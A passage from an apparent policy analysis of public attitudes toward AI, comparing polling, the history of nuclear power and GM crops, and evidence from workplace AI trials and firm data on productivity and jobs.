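| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

The wording of the question affects how lopsided the result looks. Pew offered a middle answer and 37% chose it, while only about a tenth of people in Quinnipiac's results fell in between. But the negative side was larger every time, and it has grown. When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, with slightly different wording, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one.

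Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, just after Blair's warning. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. September's warnings from inside the AI companies probably didn't create this majority, because 63% had already given the same answer in a February survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

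Also in September, Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The wording makes it easy to agree, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. The result shows that the fear has spread beyond specialists, but it doesn't measure how likely people think the danger is or what they would give up to avoid it.

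None of these questions is about adoption. A nurse may think that AI companies should slow down and still want her hospital to buy software that reads scans. A government that acted on the AP-NORC result would try to pace frontier development and would have no reason to interfere with the hospital's software. The same applies to a poll Fox News reported in December 2025, in which eight in ten American voters preferred careful development of AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

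### What people object to

Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported widespread pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in a separate Pew survey of 37 countries. Southern (2026) noted in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that expecting job losses was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. These surveys measure expectations, which employment data may or may not confirm.

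The next most prominent fear is losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This is a problem for the way Blair makes his case, because he warns of falling behind other countries, which was close to the bottom of the public's list.

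An international poll by the research firm Public First in June 2026 found similar fears. GZERO Media (2026) lists job displacement, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors among the most common. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Economics Observatory adds damage to human skills, loss of privacy and the spread of false information.

Gillespie and colleagues found that a little over two-thirds of people were concerned about environmental damage, the complaint most relevant to data centres, compared with 85% for cybersecurity. But they did the fieldwork in late 2024, before many of the local disputes over data centres, and a national average would hide strong feelings in a town about to get one.

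If 45% of UK adults see AI as a risk to society, very few of them have protested. TBI describes the March Against the Machines in London as one of the largest anti-AI protests to date. Pew's 37-country report includes a photograph of protesters outside OpenAI's London offices on 28 February 2026, very probably from the same march. Attendance had grown fast since the year before, but was still only a few hundred, which is small for a London march. Politicians who feel under pressure are probably responding more to polls and local disputes than to protests.

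### Whether hostile people avoid AI

People who use AI tend to like it more. In TBI's 2025 poll, more than half of those with no experience of AI saw it as a risk, compared with a quarter of regular users. Gallup also found, across countries, that frequent users trust AI more and worry about it less. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup doesn't know whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it. Something else could also drive both use and trust. TBI's regular users were more often young, well-off and male, and such people might be relaxed about AI even if they had never tried it.

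Still, most Americans who dislike AI use it. In the Annenberg survey, 46% of non-users, 47% of light users and 34% of heavy users had a negative view of AI. Even among heavy users, only 23% had a positive view. Given the sizes of the three groups, about five in six people with a negative view were users.

AI use has also grown while opinion of it has worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of American adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share using it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Use and worry both rose in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again in late 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. The share of employees who used AI at work rose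 from 54% to 67% across those countries, and from 37% to 60% in Britain.

Surveys of different people at two dates can't rule out that adoption would have grown faster if people had trusted AI more. But distrust evidently does little to stop individuals from using it. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees who never use AI at work why they don't, 58% said that it wasn't helpful, required or used in their jobs. Only 12% said that they didn't trust it, although the figure was between 15% and 20% in several rich countries, including the United States. This seems to conflict with TBI's finding that distrust is the greatest barrier, but the two surveys asked different groups of people, and someone who has no use for AI at work may have other reasons for avoiding it at home.

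If public hostility slows adoption, it probably does so mainly through politics, when voters who use AI themselves support governments that restrict it. Opinion surveys can't measure how much that happens.

### Whether the real problem is distrust of government

TBI argues that the techlash is a sign that governments haven't shown they can manage the change. The best evidence for this is Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. Confidence in institutions was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62. With the other factors in the model held constant, a person one standard deviation higher on institutional confidence was 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust in AI. The coefficient for perceived risk was only −0.08. People who see the same dangers apparently trust AI more if they think somebody competent is in charge.

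However, the measure of confidence covers much more than government. It combines the belief that current laws are adequate with confidence that governments, technology companies, other businesses, universities and health organisations will develop and use AI in the public's interest. A person who thinks well of their government could still score low because they distrust OpenAI. Believing that all these bodies will use AI well is also close to trusting AI, which is what the measure is used to predict. The model shows that the two are associated, but not that confidence causes trust.

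American party politics gives TBI some further support. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Some of that gap may reflect distrust of the people in power, since the Republican president opposes slowing AI down. Many Americans don't trust either party on AI, with 39% saying that neither could do a good job of handling it. But distrust of President Trump can't be the whole explanation, because most Republicans also thought AI was developing too quickly.

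The international evidence supports TBI's claim less well. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, 55% of people had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Finland and Norway are both known for high trust in government, yet Finland had the lowest trust in AI of all 47 countries in the Melbourne study, at 25%, and Norway had the highest of any advanced economy, at 54%.

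The reasons people give don't settle the matter, because people may not know why they are worried, and someone who names job losses may also expect no help from the government. But some objections are plainly about government and others aren't. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated that President Trump would let AI companies do whatever they wanted, and Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A government that tested AI systems properly might well reassure Stewart, but Theusch could still lose his job to self-driving trucks that had passed the tests.

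## What earlier technologies show about late adoption

Poor countries have usually adopted new technologies decades later than rich ones. This seems to support Blair's claim that failing to absorb a technology brings lasting disadvantage, but late adoption may itself be caused by whatever keeps a country poor, and some countries that started very late are now among the richest in the world. Nuclear power, TBI's main example of a backlash that did lasting damage, also has a more complicated history than the July commentary suggests.

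### How late countries were, and what it cost them

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

People seldom recorded when a technology came into serious use, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. In their model, use rises steeply at first, when each improved version adds a lot, and then the curve flattens. A country whose curve is still steep when the American curve is already fairly flat probably started later. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

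The method is rough. In almost a third of the 1,278 cases with enough data, it dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those estimates. Their finding that adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries is more reliable. When one technology was invented ten years after another, its lag was about four years shorter.

To estimate how much adoption lags reduce income, they first assumed that lags alone caused income differences between countries. In their model, each extra year of lag lowers a country's income per person by about 2%, so a country that adopts every technology 20 years after the United States would be about a third poorer than the United States. They compared these predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries and concluded that lags account for at least a quarter of the differences.

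A quarter is a large share for one factor, so it supports Blair's claim that there is a disadvantage. It doesn't support his claim that the disadvantage compounds, because in this model the income gap widens only if the country's lag grows longer.

### Having a technology and using it

A country has the telephone once someone installs the first line, but most of its firms may wait decades for one. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured when each of 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and, separately, how intensively it was used. They found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, but the gap in how intensively they use it is wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

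Comin and Mestieri's study is the best historical evidence for a disadvantage that grows. Average income in the countries they class as Western, which include Japan, was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. They estimate that changes in when technologies arrived and how much they were used account for about three-quarters of the widening, with late arrival mattering more in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth. They don't try to explain why some countries used technologies so much less. Their model allows for many possible causes, from a lack of roads or credit to interest groups that get politicians to limit a technology. Public hostility could be one of these causes, but their results don't show that it was important.

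AI has already arrived almost everywhere. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) report that the United States produced more than 70% of the world's generative AI traffic at launch and only about 25% a month later. They estimate that mechanical spinning took an average of 117 years to reach a country and the internet took six. If AI follows the same pattern, countries will differ mainly in how much they use it. That favours Blair's emphasis on using AI in hospitals and tax offices over worry about which country gets it first.

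Fink and colleagues also see signs that the gap in use is closing for digital technologies. They estimate that developing countries use 4G mobile networks more intensively than advanced ones, after allowing for income. But their 4G data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Their estimates for personal computers and the internet in developing countries are still about half the advanced level or a little less, so it is too early to say that digital technology has ended the old pattern.

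### Whether being late makes a country poor

The same countries tend to adopt new technologies early. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' rankings by level of adoption are very similar from one technology to the next. This suggests that lasting features of a country matter more than its decisions about particular technologies, such as railways or computers.

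In another study, Comin and Hobijn found that the most important influences on the speed of adoption were education and skills, the type of government, openness to trade, and whether a country had adopted the technology's predecessors. Good schools and competent government also make a country richer in ways unrelated to new technology. A country with few schools and corrupt courts will probably get tractors late, and it would probably still be poor even if it got them on time. If so, the correlation between late adoption and low income exaggerates what a country would gain by adopting sooner.

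The finding about predecessors supports Blair's warning, because it suggests that a lack of practice with one technology can delay adoption of the next. But some countries may have been good at adopting both technologies for the same reasons, not because the first gave them practice.

Blair is mostly worried about rich countries with good universities and fast internet hesitating for a few years. The diffusion studies offer little evidence about that, because most of the variation in them is between countries as different as the United States and Nigeria, over lags of several decades.

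### Catching up and losing a lead

Japan is the most useful case, because its government had kept foreign technology out on purpose. For more than two centuries the shoguns allowed very little foreign trade, and they fell from power in the 1860s. In 1870 Japanese income per person was 42% of the average for the countries that now make up the OECD, according to the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper. Japan then quickly imported railways, telegraphs and factories. Income per person reached 56% of the average by 1920, and by 1980 it was 26% above the average and about level with Britain's.

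This took more than a century, as Blair could fairly point out, but the East Asian "tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) did it faster. They had often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than countries in sub-Saharan Africa did, yet they adopted newer ones about as quickly as the OECD countries. Their incomes per person grew by around 6% a year from 1960 to 1995. Latin America was quicker than average to adopt technologies invented before 1950 and slower than average to adopt later ones. In both regions, how quickly a country adopted older technologies was a poor guide to how quickly it would adopt newer ones.

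Britain lost its lead in nuclear power, and being first didn't help it much once it had trouble building reactors on time. It opened the world's first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956, and by 1985 it had 38 reactors, behind only the United States and France, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). It has completed one since 1990. Its difficulties began well before Chernobyl. Builders started work on the Dungeness B station in 1965, and it didn't produce electricity until 1983. China connected its first reactor to the grid only in 1991, but it has been building new ones in four to six years.

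### Whether fear held back nuclear power

The Tony Blair Institute argues that public anxiety and reactive politics after three accidents contributed to decades of nuclear stagnation. The evidence for this differs greatly between the accidents.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the weakest case, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then. Orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (2011) found that about 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979, and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

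Koomey and Hultman put most of the decline down to economics. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to around 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which left utilities with far more generating capacity than they needed. Interest rates peaked at about 20% just as the industry was borrowing to finish very expensive projects. Some builders had started work with as little as 10% of the design complete. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed reactors under construction, but they think the other factors together mattered more.

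This shows that the accident didn't start the decline. Public opposition may still have contributed, because the anti-nuclear movement was older than the accident and opponents can make a reactor more expensive through lawsuits, delays and demands for extra safety features. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics. Some of the economic causes of the decline may therefore have had political origins.

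The case is stronger for Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor exploded in 1986. In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, Csereklyei (2014) studied reactor construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that Chernobyl reduced them worldwide. Three Mile Island did not, but it had a lasting effect in the United States. In some regions, Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years.

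Makarin and colleagues also found a sharp slowdown after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. In their preliminary results, each democracy with nuclear power added between 0.7 and 1.2 fewer reactors a year after 1986, depending on the statistical model, compared with a fall of at most 0.3 elsewhere. But they counted reactors in operation rather than new orders, so Csereklyei's figures on construction starts are better evidence. American reactors took about twelve years to build by the end of the 1970s, so a fall in openings in the late 1980s mostly reflects utilities' decisions, long before Chernobyl, to cancel orders or not place them.

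They also found that after Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies cast more anti-nuclear votes. British MPs sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other safety issues. Public anxiety seems to have done more damage because a rival industry stood to gain from it. AI competes with many workers, but no single industry as rich as oil and coal has the same interest in stopping it, and AI companies are now powerful lobbyists themselves.

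### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan is the best support for TBI's argument. Within months the government permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, prices and the operation of German power plants, and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the nuclear closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the phase-out cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed more people. In a 2020 version of the paper, they had estimated about $12 billion a year. In both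 versions, the cost was much larger than any reasonable estimate of the benefit from avoiding nuclear accidents.

Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power was less of a panic than it looks. Germans had protested against nuclear sites since the 1970s, and around 2000 the government negotiated a plan to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures, then brought them forward again after Fukushima. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. TBI's phrase "reactive political decisions" describes the speed of the first closures better than it describes the phase-out policy.

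The German case is still a serious warning to anyone who wants to restrict AI. People could easily picture a meltdown, but nobody could identify who had died from the extra coal smoke. If a government banned an AI diagnostic tool that works, the patients whose tumours were missed as a result would be just as hard to identify, and voters might never take them into account.

The published estimate of Germany's loss from giving up nuclear power is roughly 0.1% to 0.25% of national income a year. The policy was bad and caused many deaths, but a loss of that size is far from a profound economic disadvantage. The comparison may understate the loss from slow AI adoption, though, because Germany could replace nuclear electricity with other electricity. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) compared AI to electricity, the internal combustion engine and the internet. If they are right, a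 country that used much less AI would lose something in nearly every industry.

### How far AI resembles a reactor

A ban on using AI software is harder to enforce than a ban on building nuclear reactors. A reactor needs a site, a licence, a grid connection and years of work, so a government can be confident that nobody will build one secretly. Using AI software requires none of these, and a worker whose employer forbids it can open a chatbot on a phone. A ban on AI software is also easier to undo. A hospital could subscribe to a model within days of the ban ending, though learning to use it well would take longer. A country that stops building reactors loses engineers and suppliers that may take decades to replace.

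Data centres are much more like reactors. They are large, expensive and fixed in place, they need the grid, and local people can block them. So the nuclear analogy fits the moratoriums that TBI uses it against better than it fits the everyday adoption that Blair is mainly defending.

The history of nuclear power offers a better argument against blanket freezes on new AI tools. Makarin and colleagues found that when democracies stopped building reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and that older plants had more accidents. A health service that froze approvals of new AI tools might similarly keep using older, less accurate ones. This argument applies less well to frontier development, where many people fear newer models because they are more capable.

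### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops, which TBI's July commentary doesn't mention, are in some ways a closer match, because European governments restricted the technology's use and not just its development. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2015 it allowed member states to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half did. European farmers have since grown only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

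In 2014, the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled the results of 147 studies from around the world. On average, GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and had cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries. The National Academies of Sciences reported in 2016 that national data from the United States, which adopted GM crops early and widely, showed no clear sign that yields had grown faster. European farmers, who already had high yields, may not have lost much.

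Poor countries probably lost more. The economists Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender estimated in 2023 that bans had limited the global gain from GM crops to a third of its potential, and that poor countries would benefit most from lifting them. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that European attitudes helped persuade African governments to keep GM crops out. If he is right, some of the losses from Europe's caution fell on much poorer people.

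Europe did lose some research. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of public acceptance in Europe. TBI expects restrictions on AI to cause similar losses of investment and talent. But Europe kept importing huge quantities of GM soya for animal feed, so it got some of the benefit of a technology that its farmers hardly used.

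The restrictions lasted partly because their supporters gave up little. GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, and European shoppers could see no advantage in GM maize. By contrast, most Americans who dislike AI use it anyway. Banning its ordinary uses would take something away from voters, so a long ban is less likely. Restrictions on uses that voters never see, such as software for processing benefit claims, might last much longer.

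### Accidents and trust

The big shifts against nuclear power followed accidents, and the worst accident had the widest effect. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl. Western countries didn't use the Soviet reactor design that failed there, but Csereklyei's results show that construction suffered well beyond the Soviet Union. A country can regulate its own AI carefully and still face a backlash because of a disaster somewhere else, so even supporters of adoption have a reason to want safety standards abroad.

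*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the 1979 accident to predict how Americans would react to a "warning shot", meaning an AI failure that does visible but not catastrophic damage. After Three Mile Island, the public became much more worried about nuclear safety and demanded and got stricter regulation. Koomey and Hultman add that the accident damaged the industry's reputation so badly largely because the industry had promised nothing like it could happen. AI companies and governments that oversell the safety of their systems would run the same risk.

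But preventing accidents may not be enough. Europeans turned against GM crops without any comparable disaster, though they had just been through a scandal over beef. British ministers had insisted for years that beef from herds with "mad cow disease" was safe to eat, but in March 1996 they admitted that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. A few weeks earlier, British supermarkets had begun selling tomato purée clearly labelled as GM. It sold well at first, but by 1999 they had taken it off the shelves. This fits TBI's view that hostility to a technology can be distrust of the people in charge of it, though campaigns by environmental groups and dislike of the seed company Monsanto also played a part.

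## What workplace trials and company data show

How much a country loses by adopting AI slowly depends on how much AI raises the output of its workers and firms. The economic forecasts assume that AI saves about a third of the labour on tasks it suits. Some trials have found savings of that size on short tasks, but company records and national statistics show much less extra output so far. The evidence on jobs is disputed.

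### Trials of AI at work

People who choose to use AI may be younger, keener or better at their jobs than people who don't, so comparing the two groups can make AI look more useful than it is. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning who may use AI or which tasks they may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the groups will be alike in other respects, so a large difference in results probably comes from AI.

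The first well-known studies date from 2023. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as drafting a press release, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and got better marks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support staff whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Both studies involved short tasks with a clear end, and used models that are now several generations old.

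Larger trials in ordinary offices found smaller effects. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, randomly chose which of 7,137 workers at 66 firms would get an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used it spent two hours less a week on email, but the researchers couldn't detect any change in the amount or kind of work people did.

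Results for software developers conflict. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering almost 5,000 developers, those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found a slowdown in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In their trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

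Both findings may be right. Developers who know a large project well have less to gain from a tool without that knowledge, and the company trials counted finished tasks rather than hours.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference. But METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because many of the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.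 METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem.

As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to recruit people for trials that make them work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave everyone AI and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for adapting AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI. It also used only one task, which suits AI unusually well because a program's speed is easy to check. Still, if changing the model makes that much difference, a trial's results can be out of date within a year.

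### The British government's own trials

Government office work is closer to what Blair wants to change than open-source software development is. The British government has run several trials of AI assistants, but none used random assignment to measure AI's effect on output.

The largest trial gave 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) put the average saving at 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year. That figure comes from a survey in which users picked a range for the time they thought they saved each day, and analysts averaged the midpoints. Only 7,115 people replied. About a fifth of licence holders hadn't used Copilot in the previous month, but only 2% of those who replied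 had never used it, so the survey probably missed many people who saved nothing. There is also reason to be cautious about users' own estimates, since the developers in METR's study misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same experiment and evaluated its own 1,000 licences. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity.

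The analysts used a stricter method. Participants kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If someone didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. This made a big difference to the results for some kinds of work.

| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After the adjustments |
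|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Even so, the two evaluations roughly agree on the amount of time saved. Across all the tasks in the diaries, the adjusted saving averaged about 26 minutes a task. Around 320 people returned a diary, so the saving per person averaged a little under two hours a week, or just over 20 minutes a day, which is close to the cross-government figure.

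The Government Digital Service largely treated time saved as productivity gained, while analysts at the Department for Business and Trade asked whether the department had got more done. Colleagues without Copilot licences said they hadn't noticed any improvement. Some participants used the saved time for policy work, but others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. The analysts found no evidence of a productivity gain, but they said productivity hadn't been a key aim and they had collected little data on it. Their finding therefore doesn't show that Copilot failed to make the department more productive.

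They also timed 11 people on set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for the others, and did it better. They made slides faster but much less accurately, and were slower and worse at analysing data in Excel. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, but they suggest that Copilot's effect varies widely between tasks, which an average over all office work would hide.

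Later trials have the same weaknesses. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) evaluated a six-month Copilot trial with 3,549 staff. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that they saved an average of 19 minutes a day. The department didn't allocate licences at random or measure performance beforehand, and it relied on what staff reported (Technology Record, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, 2026). Ministers announced that more than 1,000 technical staff had saved almost an hour a day with coding assistants (UK government, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*). *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Civil Service World) mentions the underlying report's caveat that respondents may have overestimated the savings out of optimism.

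### What happens inside firms

Denmark is a good place to study AI's effects on pay and jobs because researchers there can link surveys to tax records. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could help with, including accounting, software development and teaching. They compared changes in pay and hours up to December 2024 between workers who adopted chatbots and similar workers who didn't.

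The two groups fared the same, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who reported large benefits, earned no more than they would have otherwise. But where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people, 93% of workers had used them and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces with AI initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output.

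This study can't show that AI doesn't raise productivity, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts later than 2022, so they measured pay, hours and employment but not output. A firm could have produced more with the same staff and kept the extra profit. An earlier version of the paper also put the average time saving at only about 3% of working hours. Even if workers had received half of such a small gain, their pay would barely have changed.

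Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, came closer to measuring output. They analysed 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. Coding productivity rose, both with assistants that suggest code and with agents that write it on their own. But the gains didn't fully carry through to the amount of software firms produced or the number of people they employed. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which another developer checks a change before it goes in. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

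Executives have noticed little effect on their firms as a whole. In February 2026 Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. That would add a little under half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, in line with the more moderate economic forecasts. These are only expectations, and the executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

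Official counts of AI use are lower. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in September 2025 that 23% of businesses used some form of AI, up from 9% two years earlier. The US Census Bureau's figure was about 10% at the time and rose to about 17% by the end of the year, after the bureau began asking about AI in any part of the business, not just in producing goods or services. These counts give a five-person café the same weight as a bank, and small firms use AI less.

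### What the national figures show

American output per hour rose by more than 2% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's gains were starting to appear.

AI may have contributed to American productivity growth over those two years, but British figures make it hard to be confident. Output per hour in Britain hardly grew over the same period, although British firms seem to have used AI about as much as American ones. The British figure may be wrong, because the statistics office has had serious problems with its employment survey. American productivity had also started to recover in 2023, when few firms used AI for anything important. Business investment, people changing jobs after the pandemic and new companies could all have contributed.

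A gain of the size found in the office trials would barely show up in national data. Suppose a quarter of a country's workers save 5% of their time with AI, and half of the saved time goes into extra output. National productivity would then rise by about 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, and statisticians often revise productivity growth by more than that. The national figures can't distinguish a modest effect from none, but they make a very large effect up to the end of 2025 unlikely, at least outside the United States.

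### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that people have lost jobs to AI comes from American payrolls. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it can do. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work rather than to help with it.

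The explanation is plausible, because a new graduate's work often consists of the well-defined tasks that AI does best. However, the researchers knew only which occupations AI could affect, not which firms had adopted it. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies were finding that they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Firms that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which mostly hurts young workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the pattern remained when they excluded technology companies, and their method removed the effect of shocks that hit a whole firm. These checks make other causes less likely but don't rule them out, since a firm under pressure might cut junior office jobs first for reasons unrelated to AI.

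Humlum and Vestergaard tested the explanation more directly. They found a similar fall in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, then compared employers that had taken up chatbots with those that hadn't. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost young workers at much the same rate as the rest, so the adopters weren't driving the fall.

This is the best challenge to the payroll study, but there are possible replies to it. About 40% of workers at Danish employers with no AI initiative had used chatbots at work, so the comparison group wasn't free of AI. An employer might also hold off hiring because it expects AI to do the work in a year or two. A study of American firms by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum also conflicts with the Danish results. It identified adopters by their job adverts for AI specialists, and found that these firms went on to employ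 fewer junior staff than others did, mainly because they hired fewer. But a firm can buy chatbots for everyone without hiring a specialist, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts are a good guide to who uses AI tools.

Data up to 2025 don't show the feared job losses among workers in general. But job prospects have worsened for young people entering occupations exposed to AI, and AI may be part of the reason. The Danish records end in 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, so they provide little evidence of how those agents have affected junior developers since.

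### Where the gains go

The simplest reason a large gain on a task becomes a small gain for a firm is that the task is only part of the job. If a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI halves that, the week's work takes 15% less time. If checking the AI's code takes an extra 5% of the week, the saving falls to 10%. If the finished software has to wait for a lawyer's approval, customers may not get it any earlier.

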